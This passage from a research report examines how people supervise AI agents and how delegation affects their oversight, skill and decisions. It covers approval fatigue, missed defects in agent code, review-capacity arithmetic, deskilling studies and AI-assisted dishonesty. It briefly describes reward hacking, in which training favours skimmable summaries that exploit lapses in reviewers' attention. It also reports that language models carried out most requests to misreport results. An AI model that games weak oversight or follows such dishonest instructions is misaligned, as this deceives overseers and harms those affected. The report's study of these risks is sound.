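*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, regard this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports. Some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

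Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approval could also affect how future agents behave. If developers use approvals as a sign of success in training, a tired user's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a form of reward hacking that exploits lapses in the user's review. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured how often it happens.

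### Knowing what a mistake looks like

A supervisor with plenty of time can still miss a fault they don't know how to recognise. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

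Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. When they failed to fix one, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, practice at delegating does little to make up for not knowing how to do the work.

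These participants were judging finished code, so the same lack of skill would also make it hard to judge a chatbot's suggestions. Agents could make the problem worse over time if people who hand over whole tasks lose the skill they need to check the work, as Bainbridge's argument implies. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Experiments on learning test this more directly than interviews.

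Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one problem-free task in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one obvious failure won't keep a supervisor alert through a long session.

### Two harmful actions among two hundred

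A simple calculation shows how limited time and imperfect attention combine. Suppose an agent takes *N* actions, of which a share *h* are harmful. A supervisor checks a random share *r* of them before they take effect, and spots a share *d* of the harmful actions that she checks. The expected number of harmful actions she catches is

caught = *N* × *h* × *r* × *d*

If an agent takes 200 actions and 1% of them are harmful, a supervisor has two harmful actions to find. If she reads 20% of the actions and recognises 80% of the harmful ones she reads, she catches 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 of them on average. About 1.7 go through, even though she is good at recognising harmful actions.

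She could try to read all 200 actions. At 38.6 seconds each, the median time per decision with the full log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this would take more than two hours, compared with 26 minutes for 40 actions. If she stayed equally alert throughout, she would catch 1.6 of the two on average. But if she became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and spotted only 13.6%, she would catch an average of 0.27, slightly fewer than when she read one action in five.

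She could instead use her 40 checks on high-stakes actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company. If those 40 include 80% of the harmful actions, she catches 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 of them.

| Method of review | Actions checked | Share of faults spotted when checked | Harmful actions caught, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 40 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Everything, with full attention | 200 | 80% | 1.60 |
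| Everything, with habitual approval | 200 | 13.6% | 0.27 |
| High-stakes actions only | 40 | 80% | 1.28 |

If she reviews high-stakes actions instead of a random sample, she catches four times as many harmful actions for the same amount of reading. The gain depends on how well someone can predict which actions will be harmful. If the 40 selected actions include only a fifth of the harmful ones, she does no better than with a random sample. She also needs context to judge the selected actions. A rule that flags outgoing email would alert her to the invoice file, but she would still need to know what the agent had put in it.

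*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that decide which of an agent's actions a person should review. Each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest number of referrals is lower than the total number of actions. A system that refers 500 actions a day is not necessarily safer than one that refers five.

### What experienced users do

The most detailed public data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.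 A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic's explanation is that users learn to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but as the company acknowledges, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). We also can't tell from the data how many problems users missed, so we don't know whether they caught a larger share as the interruption rate rose.

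Across the wider set of products built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Supervision was therefore least common on the tasks that are hardest to follow. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

People sometimes intervened less without getting worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

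All of this evidence comes from one company, and much of it concerns software, where people can test the result before they use it. Someone who supervises an agent doing legal or medical work may need as much expertise to check the result as to produce it. Claude Code also asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected the data. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans skip most approval prompts unless the user has chosen another setting, so the figures may not reflect how new users behave now.

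### Fewer checks in better places

Critics argue that requiring constant approval can make people less safe by using up the attention they need for the few decisions that matter. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has an interest in lighter rules, but the studies of habitual approval support its argument.

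People also seem more willing to object when they have a real choice. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one of many commands in a day. It doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught, because some of the rejections were probably matters of taste.

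Reviewing a plan also has some of the advantages of judging advice, because the person can consider a single proposal at their own pace before the agent acts. Park and colleagues analysed developers' online discussions and found that many developers put most of their effort into this stage. They listed the files the agent could change and the things it must not touch, and some then left it to run for long periods. But a plan can't anticipate everything. One developer said that the agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing, and that he sees the guesses only when he reviews the result.

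Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where to place checks during a task. Each check takes time, but if the user finds an error late, the agent may have to redo everything that came after it. Their model accounts for both and chooses the check points that should minimise total time. In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment supports checking before the end, but it can't show that spaced checks are safer than constant ones, because it did not include approval at every step and mainly measured time, not harm.

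Some products already require more supervision when the stakes are higher. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions might rarely need to stop, since Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of its models' actions. The rest could still cause harm, but someone would have a chance to reverse it.

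Mitchell and colleagues favour letting people review related actions together, but they doubt that better interfaces will be enough, because explanations can be wrong and tired users may not read them. They recommend that organisations schedule breaks, share long reviewing jobs among several people and occasionally plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though they acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They also want reviewers to keep doing some of the underlying work without AI, because even a well-placed check fails if the reviewer can't recognise a mistake.

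## What people learn when an agent does the work

People usually learn to recognise mistakes by doing the work themselves, so someone who hands the work to an agent may get a good result but learn little. The same can happen with a chatbot. Most research so far has been on chatbots, so it's easier to show that AI can get in the way of learning than to show how much worse agents make the problem.

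### Why finished work no longer shows skill

People learn practical skills largely by trying something, failing and working out why. A beginner whose program produces an error message has to guess the cause, change something and run the program again. She learns a little about how the language behaves from each attempt. If software fixes the error for her, the program runs just as well, but she doesn't learn what she would have learned by fixing it herself.

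*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an earlier case in surgery. When robotic surgery arrived, the expert at the console controlled the procedure and no longer needed much help from trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees developed their own.

Before AI, finished work was decent evidence of skill, because a student who handed in a working program had probably learned how to write one. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave students a background quiz on web programming and then had them build a website. Higher quiz scores went with better websites among students who wrote most of the code themselves, but not among those who used an agent, because nearly all of their websites were good. A teacher who marked only the agent group's websites would have had trouble telling strong programmers from weak ones.

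Employers face the same problem. Yao cites experiments on hiring and start-up investing in which evaluators became 4 to 9% less accurate at screening applicants who had access to ChatGPT.

People who rely on AI can lose a skill they already had, as an experienced doctor might after years of using software. This is called deskilling. A beginner who relies on AI may never form the skill at all, which is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with and the beginner's finished work may look fine throughout.

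### Substitute and complement modes

Whether AI helps or harms learning depends partly on whether the learner keeps making an effort. In what Yao calls the substitute mode, the AI replaces the learner's practice. In the complement mode, the learner keeps practising and uses the AI for explanations, hints or checks. The same tool can be used in either mode, and the output can look identical. A learner who delegates a task may still study and criticise the result, so delegation isn't always substitution.

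Yao expresses this in a simple model:

*z* = *L*(*e*, *a*)

Here *z* is the skill a person can use without AI, *e* is the effort she puts into practice, and *a* is how much she uses AI. Yao assumes that more effort builds more skill and that AI makes effort more productive. But without effort, AI builds no skill, so *L*(0, *a*) = 0.

One function that fits these assumptions is *z* = *e*(1 + *a*). Suppose a learner practises for ten hours without AI and gains 10 units of skill. With AI use of *a* = 0.5, the same ten hours would give her 15 units. If using AI leads her to practise for only six hours, she gains 9 units, slightly less than she would have without it. If she hands all the work to the AI, she gains no skill. At *a* = 0.5, she learns more with AI only if her effort falls by less than a third.

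These numbers are invented, and the model assumes without proof that AI makes practice more productive. But the model helps explain why studies of similar tools can reach opposite results. It also suggests that agents could harm learning more than chatbots, because they need less input from users, whose effort could then fall further.

### Building a website with an agent

The experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They recruited computer science students at two US colleges, most of them postgraduates, and analysed the results of 54. The students averaged about five years of coding experience. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

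Balepur and colleagues randomly gave each student one of two tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, showed each change for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot had no access to the student's code and refused to build the game. It answered questions about syntax with short text or generic snippets of no more than five lines, so students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Nobody told the students that a test of their understanding would follow.

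Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. All the students then answered questions about the code they had just submitted, without access to it.

| What the question asked | Correct with the agent | Correct with the limited chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and functions appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
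| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed on the second type of question would be right half the time, so agent users were only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. This may be a minor concern, since people are unlikely to remember lines they didn't write. The third type of question asked what the code was for, and agent users scored 23 percentage points lower than the other group, which is more worrying. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effects of changes. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

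Agent users also had more code to remember, which could explain some of the gap. Their games averaged about 125 lines of JavaScript, compared with 83 in the chatbot group. Balepur and colleagues checked whether students with unfinished games had received easier questions, and found that game quality explained little of the difference in comprehension.

In the final task, students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. They had to add a way to win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and create a reset button. Everyone used the limited chatbot this time. The difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.71), so the task gave no clear sign that poor understanding had left the agent group unable to continue.

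Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In their statistical model, the agent group's better starting code was associated with accuracy about 18 points higher on the final task, while its weaker comprehension was associated with accuracy about 20 points lower. This is plausible, but the researchers randomised only which tool students used, not how well they understood their code, so other differences between students could have contributed to these associations. The agent's good code might also matter less in a longer project, where more of the work would be new.

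About 79% of students' prompts to the agent simply passed on the task's requirements. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending another prompt. The file-by-file group had also scored higher on the background quiz, so their reviewing habits may not fully explain the difference. Reviewing code did not fully replace writing it in this experiment, since even this group scored below the chatbot users, who averaged about 84%.

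Many students knew that they understood less when they used the agent. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and these ratings broadly matched their test results, but they still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

The main limit of the experiment is that Balepur and colleagues compared the agent with a chatbot designed to make students write the code instead of writing it for them. An ordinary chatbot would have written the whole game, and the students could have pasted it into their files. The experiment can't show whether students who did this would have understood their code any better than the agent users did. It also tested whether students understood one program they had just made, which Balepur and colleagues distinguish from learning a skill that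 carries over to other programs.

### An ordinary chatbot can do the damage

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly. They gave 52 programmers, most with at least four years of experience, 35 minutes to do two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on the library without AI.

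The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for the group without it. AI users weren't significantly faster on average. All of them finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. It could see the participant's program and write a complete solution, but the participant had to put that solution into the program. It was therefore an advisory tool, and the loss of learning occurred without the assistant acting autonomously.

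Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more problems. The median participant in that group encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to grasp how the library worked before they could continue. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging, which is also the skill someone supervising a coding agent needs most.

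People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
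| Relied on it to fix and check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last groups both had the assistant write their code, but the people who then asked about that code scored more than twice as high. This fits the distinction between substitute and complement modes. Still, the last group had only two people, and participants chose their own way of working. The more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and might have done well anyway. The table can't show that habitual delegators would learn more if told to ask for explanations.

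*Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) found a similar pattern among students who built programs by describing what they wanted to an AI. Weaker students often gave the AI the assignment and took its solution, while explanations from the AI predicted better learning. These findings are also only associations, but a second set of data makes it less likely that the pattern came from a few people's unusual habits.

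Students who use chatbots can also have trouble remembering their own code, much as the agent group failed to recognise its code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT averaged 0.89 on a programming task, compared with 0.69 for students without AI, but they scored 0.41 against 0.53 on a quiz about the content. Straight after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 85% of the others. The gap in quiz scores was about the same two days later, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

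The chatbot's design also affects how much people learn. Yao reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics, in which a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but without the loss in exam grades. Both versions only gave advice, but they differed in how much of the problem they left for the student to solve.

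### Beginners and experts

Experienced people may be better able to learn from AI because they can judge its output against what they already know. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers tested this with patent lawyers. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), one group followed their usual process and the other had a specialised AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims.

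*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a three-month trial of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, 91 of whom completed it. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Access to AI improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days.

The lawyers also reviewed a patent document without AI at the end of the trial. A Korean summary of the results, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool outperformed their control group by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers who had used it, those with less than seven years of experience, showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors' drafts. Their scores were more spread out than the junior control group's, with more at both the top and the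 bottom. Autor and his co-authors read this as a sign that AI helped some juniors learn faster and took the place of learning for others.

Only 24 junior lawyers did the review without AI, and seven of them were in the control group, so the results for juniors are very uncertain. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and it would presumably prefer to find that the tool teaches beginners, which makes the lack of a gain among juniors a little easier to believe. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. A junior lawyer whose assisted drafts look like a senior colleague's has little reason to suspect a problem.

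Yao's own study covers a longer period and far more people. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI and instead looked for practice habits that AI would probably produce: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick retries after an error.

Among most users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had reached the finals of two elite contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person. At one of these contests, newer competitors who had shifted further towards the pattern did slightly better. Their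 teams solved about 0.16 more problems for each standard deviation increase, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI practise for them, leaving those who use it alongside their own effort. The data fit this account but can't confirm it. The habits might reflect something other than AI, and elite competitors also have coaches and teammates. Some users also stopped practising, and when Yao allowed for the worst case in who dropped out, the difference between the elite group and everyone else nearly disappeared. The study suggests that the difference between these two ways of using AI may matter outside short experiments, though the effects so far are modest.

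Experts can lose skills too. Yao cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' adenoma detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. If the AI caused the decline, advice can weaken an established skill even when a doctor still carries out every procedure.

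A case study of an accounting firm is closer to using an agent because the firm's software did the work itself. According to Yao, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that relying on this software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still accountable for. The study had no comparison group using software that only advised, so it can't show whether automation eroded expertise more than advice would have.

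### When people keep what they learn

Some people get better at their work with AI and stay better when it is unavailable. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of about 5,000 customer service workers at a large software firm. An AI assistant improved the performance of new and less skilled workers by 34% but had minimal effects on the most experienced. During outages, according to Yao, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

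This is evidence against the idea that AI users always become dependent. The assistant may have shown new workers good answers to common questions, which they could remember and reuse. But workers also improve with ordinary experience, so comparing their speed with their own earlier speed doesn't by itself show how much the AI taught them. Handling chats faster is also a different skill from diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

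Chess computers are an older example. Yao cites research in which training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves. Tournaments also banned computers, which gave players a strong reason to learn to play without one.

A randomised trial with law students was also encouraging. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in their work did better later without it. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026), which describes the same trial, suggests that AI is most useful for specific tasks when lawyers can assess and build on its output, and may be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning. The trial's tasks were more structured than much legal work, and the effects of relying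 on AI for years remain unknown.

Developers can also build agents to teach. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, describes a system that places a learner in a scenario with several AI agents in different roles, such as a mentor and an explainer. The team tested it on students preparing for the bar examination. One group used a plain chatbot, another a chatbot instructed to act as an expert tutor, and the third AI Cosmos. All three systems ran on the same language model.

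| Group | Average gain, out of 100 | Gain after four weeks, in a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 15.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Chatbot acting as a tutor | 18.5 points | 16.8 points |
| AI Cosmos | 22.8 points | 18.9 points |

AI Cosmos users gained 7 points more than the plain chatbot group, or about 4.5 after adjusting for their lower starting scores. Their advantage over the tutor group was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences after four weeks, when the team tested only 18 students per group. AI Cosmos users wrote about as much as the others but spread it over 51 conversation turns instead of about 29. They may have worked through the cases in smaller steps, though the number of turns alone hardly predicted how much a student gained.

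The team evaluated its own system and excluded 20 of the 131 students, mostly for interacting too little with the AI. Those are the students most likely to let a machine do their work, so the results apply to people who were already making an effort. The trial also had no group without AI. In a second trial, on competitive programming, AI Cosmos users mastered more unseen problems than students with the tutor chatbot, but only 54 of the 140 students recruited completed all the sessions.

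These agents spent the law trial talking with students, so by this report's definitions they were mostly giving advice. The trial still shows that software built from agents need not harm learning if it is designed to make the learner do something. A coding agent is designed to finish the program, so a student who wants to learn from it has to resist letting it do all the work.

*Agentic Education* (2026) tested a course in which the coding agent Claude Code taught people to use Claude Code. The 27 participants rated their own skills, such as planning a change and dealing with an agent that had gone off track, and their average rating rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. They may well have learned these skills, but nobody tested them on it. Self-ratings are weak evidence because good assisted work can make people feel more capable than they are.

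### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chatbot in their study did. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording the question, which may have taught them something about the task. People using an agent need to ask fewer questions. In the website experiment, agent users averaged about six prompts while building the game, and chatbot users averaged about twelve.

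But the same study gives a reason to doubt that an agent's autonomy is what matters for learning. Some participants pasted the assistant's code into their programs, while others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores were not noticeably different. If copying code teaches so little, people lose little learning when an agent does the copying for them. A student who would have pasted a chatbot's answer without reading it would probably learn hardly any less by using an agent.

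An agent is likely to reduce learning more for people who would otherwise have done part of the work themselves. With a chatbot, the user usually has to break a large task into questions, run the code, notice that it fails and return with the error. An agent can do all of this. It therefore takes over the debugging that seems to have taught Shen and Tamkin's control group the most, along with the planning that a chatbot often leaves to the user. A learner can still ask the agent to explain each step, but it will finish the task whether or not she asks.

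Schoolwork could be an extreme case. A student who uses a chatbot to cheat normally has to find the assignment, copy the question and hand in the answer. An agent that controls a web browser could do all three, so the student might never read the question. She probably couldn't learn the material that way. But a student who pastes questions into a chatbot without thinking about them also learns very little, so the added harm depends on how many students would otherwise have thought about the questions.

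Advice alone can clearly reduce learning, and agents probably add to the loss by making it easier to hand over a whole task. How much they add is unknown because the most useful comparison, between what people learn with an agent and with an ordinary chatbot, is missing. Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot that refused to do the work, while Shen and Tamkin tested an ordinary chatbot but no agent. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared coding agents with copilots, assistants that leave more of the work to the developer, but it examined productivity and how people worked, not what they learned.

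A better experiment would randomly assign beginners to work without AI, with an ordinary chatbot that can write full solutions, or with an agent running on the same model. Everyone would do the same projects over several months, then do new ones without AI. If the chatbot and agent groups did equally badly, the harm would come from handing over the thinking. If the agent group did worse, the difference would measure the additional harm from using an agent. A fourth group could use an agent that leaves some of the planning and debugging to the learner, to test whether this design would prevent the loss.

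A longer study with a group working without AI would be hard to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings, which is manageable for an hour-long session but much harder over several months.

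## How delegation changes the choices people make

People who hand a task to an agent also hand over the decisions it involves. A decision has roughly five stages: noticing that there is something to decide, setting aims, finding options, weighing them and committing to one. An agent can carry out all five, whereas an adviser can help with the first four but the person still has to commit to an option.

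Suppose Maria wants to replace a broken washing machine for less than £500.

| Stage | With an adviser | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Maria sees that the machine is leaking | Maria sees the leak, or the agent reads an email about her expiring warranty and suggests a replacement |
| Setting aims | She decides what matters, perhaps after the adviser mentions energy use | She gives a budget, and the agent assumes the rest |
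| Finding options | The adviser lists five machines | The agent searches through 80 and discards most of them |
| Weighing | The adviser compares the five, and Maria can disagree | The agent ranks them by its own criteria |
| Committing | Maria pays | The agent pays |

In practice the stages overlap, because people often discover what they want while comparing options. Maria might see a quieter machine for £30 more and realise she would like to hear the television while it runs. If an agent has already discarded that machine because of its price, she never gets the chance to change her mind. The machine that arrives may work well, but she would have no way of knowing she would have preferred the quieter one.

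### Accepting the machine's answer

A person who keeps the final decision may still do little more than approve what the AI suggests. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator for part of a task but keeps thinking. Cognitive surrender is also broader than automation bias, which they limit to specific errors.

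Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

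In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed the wrong answers they received about 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

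The 80% figure probably overstates how often people surrendered their judgment to the chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random.

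In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants. People can evidently scrutinise an AI's answers more when they have a reason to, but even the participants given incentives and feedback accepted most of the wrong ones.

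Yao cites research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists, as well as novice physicians, made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice at all. In another study that Yao cites, physicians reflected more critically when a system contradicted their own assessment. AI advice can therefore prompt people to think again, provided that they have already formed a view, but someone who delegates the whole decision may not have formed one.

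All of this evidence concerns advice, so cognitive surrender can occur without an agent. But the participants who rejected wrong answers saw them before committing, and Maria won't have that chance if her agent pays before she sees its choice.

People could limit the damage by delegating only the decisions that AI makes better than they do, but they seem to be poor judges of which those are. Yao reports that Fügener and colleagues found that people delegate knowledge work to AI badly because they misjudge what they know, while AI systems that could pass work to people did so efficiently.

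Fügener and colleagues had earlier found that AI advice makes people's answers converge. Each person became more accurate but lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI were far less effective than groups without it. More accurate individuals can form a less accurate group. For example, if five people each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If an AI raises each person's accuracy to 80% but they all give the AI's answer, the vote is right only 80% of the time, because nobody is left to correct a shared mistake. Agents running on the same model could also make people's choices converge, without anyone noticing.

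### Dishonesty at one remove

Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and received one cent for each point they reported. Reporting honestly would earn about 35 cents on average, while always reporting a six would earn 60.

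The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Participants who delegated instructed the machine in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
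| A machine trained on examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

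Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how dishonest cheating makes people feel. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit is a more underspecified instruction, which lets people leave the method to the machine and avoid thinking of themselves as liars. But honesty also fell by 20 points when participants had to write every rule, which the researchers had not expected. Having a machine make the report therefore seems to reduce honesty even when the person specifies exactly what it should do.

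Some people may not have understood the profit setting as a request to cheat. The result held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but this doesn't show what participants believed. In practice, the misunderstanding would be just as harmful. Köbis and colleagues cite ride-sharing algorithms, told to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create surge pricing artificially. This could happen even if no manager had asked for it.

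The results were less alarming when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they now usually do with AI. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. Participants classed about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked machines for more of it. A later study used a tax task in which 35% of declared earnings went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted human agents to declare.

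The human and AI agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, did more to stop them than a general reminder about fairness. All four models are now old. Current ones may refuse more often, but not necessarily, since the oldest of the four, GPT-4, responded best to the warnings.

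Delegating to an AI thus removes both the discomfort of telling a lie oneself and the chance that a human agent will refuse to tell it. Advice doesn't remove the discomfort. If a chatbot suggests understating an income, the taxpayer still has to write down the false figure, much like the participants who reported their own rolls. She might feel excused because the software suggested it, but Köbis and colleagues did not test advice. Of the effects in this section, the increase in dishonesty is the most likely to depend on delegation, though delegating to an unscrupulous person could also produce it.

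### How agents shop

Most delegated choices involve no dishonesty, and the user wants the agent to choose well. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's choice. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to judge what would suit "a typical person". They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each.

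They fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

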